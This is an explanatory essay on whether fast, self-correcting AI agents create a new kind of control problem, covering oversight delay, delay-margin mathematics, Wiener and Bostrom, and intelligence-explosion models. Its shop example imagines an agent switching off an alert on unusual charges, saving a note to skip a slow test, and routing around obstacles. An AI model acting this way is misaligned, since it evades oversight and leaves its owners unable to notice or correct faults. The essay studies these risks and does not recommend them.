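# Whether AI systems that correct themselves and solve problems faster than people pose a new kind of control problem

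## What self-correction, speed and control mean here

People who build and use artificial intelligence (AI) systems need to be able to direct them, correct their mistakes and stop them. AI systems increasingly find and repair their own errors, and they finish many kinds of work faster than a person could read it. Some researchers argue that these two abilities together create a new kind of control problem, which existing methods of supervision cannot solve however many resources go into them. Others see a harder version of the familiar problem of supervising a fast machine, and expect automatic checks and limits on use to keep up.

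Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks an AI system one evening for a program that calculates delivery charges. The system writes the program, tests it on some sample orders, finds that it charges nothing for deliveries to islands, rewrites the faulty lines and runs the samples again. At one in the morning, while the owner is asleep, it puts the program on the shop's website. If the samples covered the cases that matter, the owner has saved several days of work. But if the repair broke the charges for heavy parcels, customers are now paying the wrong price without anyone knowing.

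The core of such a system is a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more computing each time it is used. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many steps, using tools, with little human input between steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses the word "scaffolding" for the tools and connecting code that turn a model into an agent. In the shop, the model writes the code, and the scaffolding runs it and returns any errors to the model.

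### Self-correction and self-improvement

Self-correction means a system finding and repairing errors in its own output. The shop's agent could use an outside check, which is a signal from outside the model, because running the program showed that some charges were wrong. Program tests and proof checkers are the usual examples of outside checks. In intrinsic self-correction, the model has no such signal, so it rereads its draft and has to judge it with the same weights that produced it.

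"Self-improvement" is a looser term that covers at least three different things. The most modest is revising one answer. The weights stay frozen, so the model is the same after the task as before. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), which classifies the many methods given this label, puts a model that fixes its draft in a different category from an agent that rewrites its own codebase.

Training can also make a model better at revising. Developers may supply the training examples, or the system may generate and score its own. Either way, the model's weights change, so the improvement carries over to every later task. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* notes that when the system supplies the scores, their quality limits how much it can improve.

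Third, a model can help build its successor. According to *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), this currently involves generating training data, evaluating checkpoints (saved copies of a model partway through training) and steering training runs. This work need not change the helper's own weights, but it puts a different model in the helper's place. By contrast, revising an answer leaves the model unchanged, and training alters it. If each successor then helps to build a better one, the process becomes recursive self-improvement.

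An agent with frozen weights can still change how it behaves later by saving notes, instructions and code. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) therefore puts saved resources and updated weights on the same middle level, which it calls self-evolution. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) likewise begins by distinguishing changes that lapse when the task ends from changes that persist. This distinction matters for supervision because a persistent change can alter an agent's behavior after its model has been tested. If the shop's agent saves a note to skip the heavy-parcel test because the test is slow, the agent will behave differently next week, although its model is identical to the one that safety testers examined.

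Both works also set a stricter condition for the top level, which requires a change to the procedure that produces the updates. Retraining the evaluator whose scores guide the next round of training would qualify. A model that only writes practice examples under a procedure that people have fixed doesn't meet the condition, even though it is helping with a successor.

### Four senses of speed

In the simplest sense, an AI system is fast when it completes each step in less time than a person would. This speed makes an agent hard to monitor as it works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users facing a mass of intermediate actions and outputs that arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review them.

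Speed can also come from running many copies of an agent at once. A hundred copies, each working at an ordinary human pace, do a hundred days of work every day. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) pairs speed with scale for this reason, and adds that agents and their subagents interact with one another, so an overseer has to follow their exchanges as well as their work.

Calendar time to a result is the time between someone setting a problem and a usable answer existing, including failed attempts and waits for tests and permission. A reasoning model may spend longer on each answer than an ordinary language model and still reach a correct result days sooner, because it needs fewer attempts.

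The last sense concerns the industry as a whole, in which developers are releasing new models at shorter intervals. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list shorter cycles from development to deployment as one reason it is hard to establish what skills overseers need. Testers who have learned one model's weak points have less time to use that knowledge before the next model arrives.

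A remedy for one kind of speed may do nothing for another. Making an agent pause between steps helps a person follow it but does not reduce the number of copies. Automatic filters can reduce the amount of work people have to review, but they do not give testers more time with a new model.

### Control, oversight and oversight delay

Much of the writing on losing control never defines control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from this gap and defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. Goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, do not count, and neither do goals that depend on luck, such as winning the lottery without cheating.

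They name four requirements for control. Whoever is in control must be able to set and change goals. The control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, must work. The system must have enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it, which the cybernetics literature calls requisite variety; a heater that copes with a mild winter may fail in a blizzard. The goals of the parts must not work against the goals of the whole. Control also depends on who holds it and at what level. The shop's owner can lose control of delivery charges but still be in control of the shop.

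Oversight is narrower than control. It means that people, or tools they rely on, observe what an AI system does and can correct or stop it. Gaube and colleagues point out that intervening requires both the understanding to see that something needs doing and the causal influence to do it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives more specific requirements. Reviewers need usable evidence, enough time to study it, permission to intervene and a practical way to change what happens. Without these, approval is largely a formality. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines an overseer as someone prepared and positioned to monitor the system and intervene, whether or not they approve each decision. Someone who simply approves every output without examining it does not meet that definition.

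People can easily mistake the activity of checking for effective oversight. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising agents, separates perceived, behavioural and effective oversight. These mean, roughly, how sure people are of their checking, what checking they do, and whether it could expose the fault. An owner who opens the new program, reads a page of tidy code and feels satisfied has provided perceived and behavioural oversight, but that check may not be able to expose a fault.

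Oversight delay is the time from the start of a fault to an effective human response. Its four parts are noticing, understanding, deciding and acting. These closely follow the control loop, except that sensing is split in two because people can see a signal without understanding what it means. In the shop, the wrong charges begin at 1:00 a.m. and the first complaint arrives at 8:00. By 10:00 the owner has traced the problem to the new program. At 10:15 the owner decides to take the program down, which takes five minutes. The total delay is nine hours and twenty minutes, and a faster off switch would have saved at most five minutes of it. An automatic alert on unusual charges could have saved most of the seven hours before the first complaint, provided that somebody was awake to answer it.

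Only some oversight has to keep up with the AI system. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which stops or corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which uses data gathered over days or weeks to change the system so that the harm does not recur. As delays grow, real-time oversight fails before systemic oversight does.

A control loop can also fall short in ways other than reacting late. Chin and colleagues describe a guard who sees an entrance only once every three minutes, which gives an intruder two and a half minutes to get in, however quickly the guard responds to a sighting. They also describe a company that can handle any one information request but not a thousand at once. More frequent checks would help the guard, but the company needs more capacity or fewer requests.

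### Losing control, actively and passively

Loss of control here means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, and have no clear way to regain that ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term similarly, only for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Other definitions are broader. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, includes any case where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared existing definitions and found no common one. They differ on several points, including whether control might be regained.

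The answer depends partly on the definition. Chin and colleagues count any serious failure to set or achieve one's goals as loss of control, including cases where an AI system disrupts people's affairs without gaining control of anything itself. They conclude that loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time, so under their definition it can hardly be new. The narrower definition leaves the question open but excludes a good deal of real damage. Under that definition, the shop's night of wrong charges is a fault with a long oversight delay, not a loss of control.

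People can lose control of an AI system in two ways. In active loss, the system evades or opposes human oversight. The shop's agent might switch off the alert on unusual charges because the alert keeps interrupting its task. The term describes behavior and doesn't imply awareness or malice. In passive loss, people stop supervising the system. They hand over decisions out of trust or under competitive pressure, and in time the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to step in. The shop's owner might keep clicking yes when the agent asks for permission, until nobody at the shop knows how its prices are set. Mitchell and colleagues discuss this habit of clicking yes as "approval fatigue".

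*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on active loss, particularly systems that seek power, because a system that resists correction is "qualitatively harder to recover from" than one that merely behaves unpredictably. That is a fair reason for a study of the worst outcomes, but self-correction and speed bear at least as directly on passive loss. People have less reason to check an agent that repairs most of its own faults, and checking takes more effort when the agent works quickly. Both effects can occur without any resistance from the system, though a system that did resist would meet less opposition where people had already stopped checking.

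### Three tests for a new kind of problem

The first test is whether existing safeguards fail even when people spend more on them. If the shop's owner could have prevented the trouble by doubling the number of sample orders, or by paying someone to read the code, the problem is one of cost. The test has to allow for safeguards beyond human reading, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* includes automated checks, bounded permissions and independent authorisation. *Regulating AI Agents* raises the difficulty that close supervision can remove the autonomy that made an agent worth using. A safeguard that works but that no company will pay for is a serious policy problem, but it does not meet this test.

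The second test is whether safeguards fail once a system passes an identifiable level of ability, speed or independence. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports that the foundational literature on AI safety treated loss of control mainly as a threshold event, but itself treats it as a matter of degree. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades the danger from 0, where no warning signs have appeared, to 5, where the mechanisms of control are fundamentally compromised. Passive loss fits this test badly, because the owner who gradually stopped reading the approval requests could not say when control was lost.

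The third is whether the failure is permanent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its scheme on the difference between control that is extremely costly to regain and control that is impossible to regain, and only the second strictly meets the test. *The Loss of Control Playbook* includes an intermediate case, bounded loss of control, which is severe but can still be ended by people. Permanent harm is different from permanent loss of control. If the shop's agent had published customers' home addresses, nobody could have recalled them, but the owner could still have shut the agent down.

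A claim that the problem differs in kind needs all three. If an agent deletes the shop's only copy of its accounts, the loss begins at a known second and nobody can reverse it, but a cheap backup would have prevented it.

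## The argument that people cannot control what outruns their reactions

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people can be too slow to control their machines. He was answering a common assumption that nothing can come out of a machine except what its makers put in, and that people can therefore interfere with it whenever they like. Wiener granted that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but the machine can finish its task long before they do, and then their criticism comes too late to change anything. Similarly, a car can hit a wall before a driver who sees it has time to brake.

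A working off switch does not solve this problem. Wiener described human action as feedback, meaning that people decide what to do next from information about what is happening now. Without that information, they resemble a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he cannot feel the position of his legs. People in charge of a machine that handles data faster than they can follow "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

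In another of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt, because by the time the owner learns that the bottles can't be sold, production should have stopped six months earlier. A person could probably keep up with every machine in the factory, but the owner learns about the lack of sales too slowly compared with the rate at which bottles pile up. The problem is relative speed, and Wiener noted that it arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

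The factory also does exactly what its owner asked. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt in time should be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Machines that learn make this harder. IBM's checkers program adjusted its strategy based on past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat its programmer. Wiener thought that with such techniques, designers and operators no longer effectively understand many of the steps a machine takes.

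Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* later that year. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces a passage in which he insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them. This is a fair answer to claims that machines have a will of their own, but it doesn't address the case of the bottle factory, where the owner's own instruction caused the ruin.

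### Fast minds and slow organisations

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an extreme difference in time scales. He defined a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. The simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical computer simulation of an entire human brain. In a passage that Milan reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), Bostrom imagines an emulation running at 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain. It would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

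To such a mind, a falling teacup would seem to drift towards the carpet for hours. If a person supervising an emulation that runs at 10,000 times human speed takes one minute to read an alert, the emulation has had the equivalent of a week to carry on with whatever caused it. This thought experiment about an imagined machine does not show how fast present AI systems finish real work, much of which involves waiting for tests, permissions and physical events.

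Bostrom separates speed superintelligence from collective superintelligence, in which many smaller minds work together. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, gives a reason the difference matters. Someone thinking ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Overseers face the same limit. If each step in investigating a fault depends on the one before, ten investigators will not finish in a tenth of the time one would take.

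*Superintelligence 5* also notes that organisations tend to move slowly compared with the people in them. A large shop can still respond to a thief within seconds, because it has worked out its procedures over months or years and stationed an employee there to carry them out. People can therefore control events that move faster than they can think if they have planned for them. It is unclear how much of a fast AI system's possible behaviour people can foresee.

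### Grace's four premises

Katja Grace, with Nathan Young and Josh Hart, set out the argument as numbered premises in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024). AI Impacts is a research project on the long-term effects of AI. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.

Grace starts from the premise that advancing AI may produce very rapid change in AI itself, in other technologies and in society. This premise combines four claims that need separate evidence. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, developers may release new systems faster than inventors produced earlier technologies of similar importance, AI may speed up the invention of other things such as weapons, and society may change faster as a result. An agent that writes a program in a minute is evidence for the first claim but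 little evidence for the others. AI Impacts lists the objection that AI may not accelerate progress much more than other technologies have.

The second premise is that faster change leaves people with less meaningful control, because they need time to make choices that are better than random. Control here includes noticing problems, responding while they are small, preparing for them and understanding a situation before choosing a response. The premise is hard to dispute as a general tendency. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, argues, for example, that if very capable agents follow soon after the first serious warning signs, researchers and governments have less time to act on what they learn from those signs.

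Third, Grace holds that events could move so fast that people have a negligible part in them. The argument depends most on this premise. The earlier premises are compatible with a gradual loss of control that more staff and better tools could offset, and only this one makes the problem different in kind rather than in degree. It also has the least support, since the argument includes no reason to expect a point at which human involvement becomes negligible instead of merely more expensive.

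The last premise is that a future that people do not help choose is likely to be bad by human standards. One objection on AI Impacts' list is that deliberate steering may never have contributed much to civilisation's survival. Wiener's condition about purpose is also relevant, because people could leave a fast system alone without much harm if it reliably did what they wanted. The premise therefore depends on how likely such systems are to have the wrong goals, which is separate from how fast they are.

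### When a delay becomes a threshold

Control theory, the mathematics of keeping systems on course, does supply a threshold of the kind the third premise needs, although only under particular conditions. Let x be the size of a fault, and suppose that it grows at a rate a if nobody intervenes. People respond in proportion to the fault they observe, with a strength k, but each response takes effect only after a delay T. The fault then changes according to

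dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − T)

With no delay, any response stronger than the growth rate brings the fault down to zero. With a delay, strength alone is not enough. Kunisch and Rodrigues prove in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) that no response of this kind works once T reaches 1/a. In other words, a times T must be less than 1. For a given strength k, the longest tolerable delay is

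arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

This comes closest to 1/a when the response is barely stronger than the fault's growth, and it shrinks towards zero as the response gets stronger.

Suppose the shop's agent sets each delivery charge partly from the charges it set last, so that any error doubles every hour. The growth rate a is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69 per hour, which puts the limit at about 1.44 hours, or 87 minutes. In that time the error grows to about 2.7 times its original size. The owner can control the error only if each correction takes effect within that limit, and even then the corrections must be gentle. If the owner corrects at twice the growth rate, the longest tolerable delay is 52 minutes.

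Now suppose the owner's reports are two hours old. At two o'clock the owner reads about an overcharge of £1 at noon, but it is now £4 and rising by £2.77 an hour. A correction sized for £1 is far too weak. If the owner makes every correction four times as strong, the overcharge levels off and then falls, but the reports keep showing the old, high figures for two hours after it has gone. The owner keeps cutting, customers pay too little, and the undercharge starts to double every hour. A response that strong would be stable only if the delay were less than half an hour.

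The result bears on two of the tests for a new kind of problem. The safeguard fails at an identifiable threshold, and strengthening the same safeguard doesn't help. But the threshold depends on both how fast a fault grows and how long the response takes, so a fast AI system may be well within it if its faults grow slowly. A slow process can also exceed it, as would happen if some harm from AI doubled every year and a government always took two years to respond in proportion to it.

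Engineers know this threshold from physical machines. In a lecture from 1989, Stein (2003) explains it with a stick balanced upright on the hand. A short stick topples faster than a long one, and people can make effective corrections only up to about two cycles per second. They therefore find it much harder to balance sticks shorter than about a foot and a half. Stein argues that no control method, however clever, can remove this limit while the person's reactions stay the same.

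### Where the threshold gives way

The limit of 1/a applies to people who react only to the size of the latest reported fault. A controller that also uses the history of the reports can tolerate a longer delay. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, studied linear controllers whose rules stay fixed over time. For a system with a single growing fault and no other complications, the longest delay these controllers can tolerate is 2/a, as Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018) also report in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*. For the shop, that would be nearly two hours and 53 minutes. Middleton and Miller warn that the controller they use to approach this limit is impractical. They also cite earlier proofs that a controller whose rules vary over time can tolerate a delay of any length.

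An owner who knows how the error grows and how long each correction takes can predict what the overcharge will be when the correction takes effect, and respond to that figure. Kunisch and Rodrigues show that this removes the fixed limit, provided that the controller keeps updating its prediction. A plan calculated once in advance would work in theory, but any small mistake in it would grow unchecked.

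Even with updates, a longer delay makes the owner's estimate less accurate. In the shop, an error in the estimate doubles for every hour of delay, so after five hours it is 32 times as large. The owner also needs a sound model of the agent, and Wiener's worry about learning machines applies here too. Nobody has equations as good as those for a falling stick to describe an agent that chooses its own steps and saves notes that change how it behaves later.

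Many faults do not grow by themselves. The charge for islands in the first version of the shop's program was zero, and it would have stayed zero until someone changed it. Each hour of delay costs the shop roughly the same amount, and there is no threshold. The bottle factory is similar because its stock rises steadily rather than doubling. Middleton and Miller prove that fixed linear controllers face a limit on delay only when a disturbance grows exponentially or keeps oscillating without dying down. A disturbance that merely accumulates can in principle be corrected after any delay, although the losses by then might have bankrupted the factory's owner.

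Switching a system off is different from correcting it little by little. If a halt stops the fault from growing, the damage depends on how large the fault is at that moment. In the earlier example, the shop's owner took nine hours and twenty minutes to take the faulty program down. Had the fault begun as one wrong price and doubled every hour, the owner would have found about 645 wrong prices, and no more would have followed. So a late halt can limit damage that late adjustments would make worse. A halt works only if the owner knows to use it and the fault has not already spread to systems that the switch does not reach.

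### What self-correction changes

An agent that repairs its own faults corrects them very quickly, so it can contain some that would grow too fast for any person to stop. This improves control as long as the agent is correcting towards the right target. In the shop, it might notice within a second that its charges were drifting and correct them long before the owner woke up.

But visible errors also used to prompt people to inspect an agent's work. Suppose that out of a hundred jobs, an older agent stops with a visible error on twenty and finishes another five with wrong results that look fine. The owner investigates the twenty stoppages and happens to discover two of the five hidden mistakes. A newer agent fixes all twenty visible errors itself, which leaves the owner with no stoppages to investigate. The owner has far less trouble, but all five hidden mistakes go unnoticed instead of three.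 The faults that survive self-correction are the ones the agent's own checks cannot detect. In terms of the delay condition, self-correction removes many faults but lengthens the time it takes to notice some of the others.

The effect is worse if the goal is wrong. Wiener's bottle factory might have stopped by accident when its warehouse filled up, and the owner would have come to see what was wrong. A self-correcting factory could treat the full warehouse as another fault and rent a second one, without any hostility to its owner. The part of the system that detects problems may not distinguish useful obstacles from harmful ones, because both keep the system from reaching its target.

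People may also stop monitoring computers of their own accord. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said the danger from computers was "essentially intellectual laziness". This danger fits passive loss of control better than active loss.

### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is that people need not react at machine speed, because automatic monitors can do it for them. There is good evidence for this outside AI, where society already depends on many machines that no person could steady by hand. Stein describes the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings that was unstable without its automatic controls but flew successfully for several years.

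The usual reply to this objection is to ask who checks the monitors. People can test a monitor for months before they rely on it and study its record afterwards, so checking it doesn't require an endless chain of other monitors. But they give up the ability to step in when it fails. Stein calls the controllers of unstable systems "operationally critical", since the system cannot safely run without them, and adds that they keep such a system stable only within a limited range of conditions. The lecture discusses the 1989 landing crash of a Gripen fighter prototype and the Chernobyl nuclear accident as catastrophes in which control systems played a traceable part.

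With AI, monitors remove the need for people to react quickly, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as a fault. A monitor that looks for unusual delivery charges will not detect that the agent is sending out customers' addresses. If the monitor is a language model, it may miss the same problems as the system it checks. Researchers have tested how well AI-assisted oversight works, and their results matter more here than the concern that every monitor needs another to watch it.

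A second way out is to slow the system down or pause it. Halving the growth rate of a fault doubles the time people have to respond, and an agent that must wait for approval before each irreversible step cannot take one before people react. Speed by itself therefore does not make control impossible, because somebody chose to let the system run that fast and could choose otherwise. But a shop that makes its agent wait until morning loses the night's work, and may lose customers to a rival that does not wait. Some systems are also dangerous to stop. Nobody can pause an unstable aircraft in flight, and a hospital or power company that came to depend on a fast agent might be in a similar position. A pause that does little harm when a company first installs a system can do serious harm once other work depends on that system.

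AI Impacts also raises the possibility that AI will speed up not only risks but also how quickly people detect and respond to them. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (AI Impacts, 2024) makes the related point that the pace at which people can take part is not fixed. This objection bears directly on the argument, because the threshold depends on the growth rate multiplied by the delay. If AI makes faults grow ten times as fast and cuts the whole delay to a tenth, that product stays the same.

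Faster tools may not shorten the whole delay. The shop's owner spent seven hours without noticing the fault, two hours understanding it, fifteen minutes deciding and five minutes acting. If AI tools made noticing and acting ten times faster, the total would still be almost three hours, about twice the 87-minute limit for a fault that doubles every hour. If they also made understanding ten times faster, the total would fall to about 70 minutes, which is within the limit. In that case the objection succeeds, provided that the owner can trust the explanation. But if the faults double every six minutes, the limit is less than nine minutes, and the owner's fifteen minutes of deciding are too long however good the tools are. This is the strongest case for a real threshold, because as long as a person has to decide, the delay cannot be shorter than the time the decision takes. Beyond some rate of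 growth, the only remedies are to let a machine decide, to slow the system down or to settle the response in advance.

The argument may also be too broad. AI Impacts notes that it seems to support worry about a wide range of technologies and may not predict which of them deserve it. A companion page, *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, adds that owning software far superior to themselves does not generally seem to have disempowered people. Both points count heavily against the idea that speed alone is enough to cause a loss of control. Aircraft control systems routinely react faster than pilots, and automated trading has moved faster than its human supervisors, sometimes at great expense, yet people still control aviation and finance.

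The argument needs more than speed to single out AI. Wiener supplied part of what is missing by pointing to machines whose operators cannot follow their steps. This matters because a slow controller has to predict what a fast machine will do, and prediction needs a good model of the machine. Self-correction adds another part, since a capable agent may look for ways around obstacles, which an autopilot does not do. A fast AI system that is predictable, has narrow permissions and can easily be switched off is much more like an autopilot, and older engineering methods ought to be enough to control it.

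## Models of AI that improves AI, and whether progress speeds up

The overcharges in the shop doubled every hour all night, but in AI research the growth rate itself might rise. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, 2025).

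*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people, AI agents, automated tests and computers can together form the loop in which AI improves AI, as long as the improvements from one round add to the capacity for the next. The argument therefore doesn't depend on a single program rewriting its own code.

Good's argument depends on an unstated premise that each improvement makes the next one easy enough. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, the second manages a 5% improvement, the third 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Delays can have a similar effect. If the first design takes a month and each later one takes twice as long as the last, ten rounds take 85 years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises this kind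 of objection to Good, arguing that an explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find or if something else the loop needs runs short.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that progress can speed up in calendar time even if each improvement takes more work than the last. This happens when the capacity to do the work grows faster than the work required.

### The returns to software research

Eth and Davidson model this race in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. The model begins when AI can do every task in AI research. It holds the amount of computer hardware fixed, so progress has to come from software, which includes training methods, data and scaffolding. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which find further improvements.

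In their illustration, each AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so one researcher needs two months, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing at that rate, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and any number of doublings takes less than eight months in total. But if the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and the four who follow them need four and a half months to write the 18 papers for the third. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress still speeds up if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, because the number of researchers doubles each time. If the work grows by more than that, progress slows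 down.

Eth and Davidson express this with a single number, r, the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Capability here means total cognitive output, so a change that makes the researchers better counts as a doubling if it is worth as much as running twice as many of them. To double capability once, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Since twice the workforce is now doing it, the time changes by half that factor:

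time for next doubling / time for last doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. When r is 2, each takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes 30 days, the next three take 21, 15 and 11 days. The first ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as capable, take 99 days in total, and the eleventh takes less than a day. When r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress slows down. If the first takes 30 days, the next four take 40, 54, 73 and 98 days.

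Taken literally, the formula predicts infinite capability by a fixed date whenever r is above 1. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this. The formula would stop being accurate sometime before that date, but it could still be a good guide to a long period of growth until it did.

The number r also doesn't measure how long the first doubling takes. In 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, and guessed that a very large AI workforce might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the first five doublings take just under ten months, compared with two and a half years at the older pace. So AI could produce years of progress in months even if the feedback loop is too weak for progress to keep speeding up.

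### Estimates on both sides of the line

The best evidence about r comes from research done by people, because nobody has observed a fully automated AI laboratory. Eth and Davidson rely on studies that compare growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort, usually measured by the number of researchers. For image recognition, the central estimate of r is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for related fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle.

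These studies measure efficiency and miss most of the gains from models that can do new things, so Eth and Davidson raise their estimate to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had growing computing power, while the model holds it fixed. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top it takes 0.71 times as long. The range therefore includes both a quick slowdown and runaway acceleration.

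Forethought reports a later estimate by Davidson and Houlden of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, so progress accelerates much more gently than at 2. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which builds on the same work, calls its model "extremely basic" and expresses little confidence in the specific numbers.

A constant r may also not be the right form. Eth and Davidson defend it in their appendix by arguing that researchers find the easier ideas first and that each idea improves software by some proportion. Transistors and solar panels followed similar curves for decades, although those curves relate cost to the amount produced, not to research. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that a mistake in this assumption could overturn their whole analysis, and that r must fall to zero as software approaches its physical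 limits, wherever those are. Ord adds that this sort of model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour but leaves out AI systems becoming more intelligent, which could make progress faster than the model predicts.

### What could slow the loop

Good's critics most often point out that ideas get harder to find, which is true of most technologies. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. But r already includes this effect, and a technology can have a high r even if it needs growing effort. Forethought estimates that each doubling of research on computer hardware has produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. Chips improved steadily instead of explosively because people did the research, and better chips did not create more people to do it.

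Scarce computing power is a more serious constraint. AI researchers learn largely by running experiments, and a million extra researchers with the same chips cannot run a million times as many experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that researchers can often predict how a large model will behave from small ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. They also acknowledge that some past discoveries may have been easy only because each new generation of hardware allowed experiments that nobody had tried. With fixed hardware, those easy discoveries would run out. Cunningham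 and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power, but got inconclusive results.

Training runs take time too, often several months for the largest models. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. With a thirtyfold gain, for example, developers could train a model in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left to make it more capable. Some improvements, such as better scaffolding, don't need a long training run. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

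Ord shows that if each round of AI improving AI takes at least some minimum time, capability cannot become infinite by a fixed date, no matter how much each round adds. Even if the time per round shrinks towards zero, it may not shrink fast enough for that to happen. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total stays under two years, but if rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total grows without limit. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could bring the time arbitrarily close to zero. A minimum time still allows very fast growth. If each round takes three months and squares a capability score that starts at 2, the score reaches 65,536 after a year.

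Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. If AI makes 90% of the work on a project instantaneous and people do the rest at their usual pace, the project goes only ten times as fast. The software itself can also limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a low-level program that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so AI can at most double its speed. They expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of the process than others, which would produce growth spurts that stop when the parts it improves less become the constraint. Eth and Davidson point out that people could concentrate on whatever tasks remained, but their model avoids the difficulty mainly by starting after AI has taken over every task.

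Copies of an AI researcher may also duplicate one another's work. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that loss and repetition increase as developers add computing power and agents, so progress will be closer to linear than explosive. In the model, when r is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last, so progress speeds up only if twice as many researchers get more than 1.41 times as much done. Estimates of r from past research already include some of this loss, but human research teams never grew as quickly as a population of copies could.

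### Loops through chips and factories

Hardware would not really stay fixed, because AI could also help to design and make chips. Forethought separates three loops, with very rough estimates for each:

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress speeds up through this loop alone | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research and engineering | Training a new model: months | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
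| Chip technology | Designing chips and the processes that make them | Refitting factories and making new chips: many months | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining the materials | Building a factory: years | About 80% | About a hundred-thousandfold, with energy captured on Earth |

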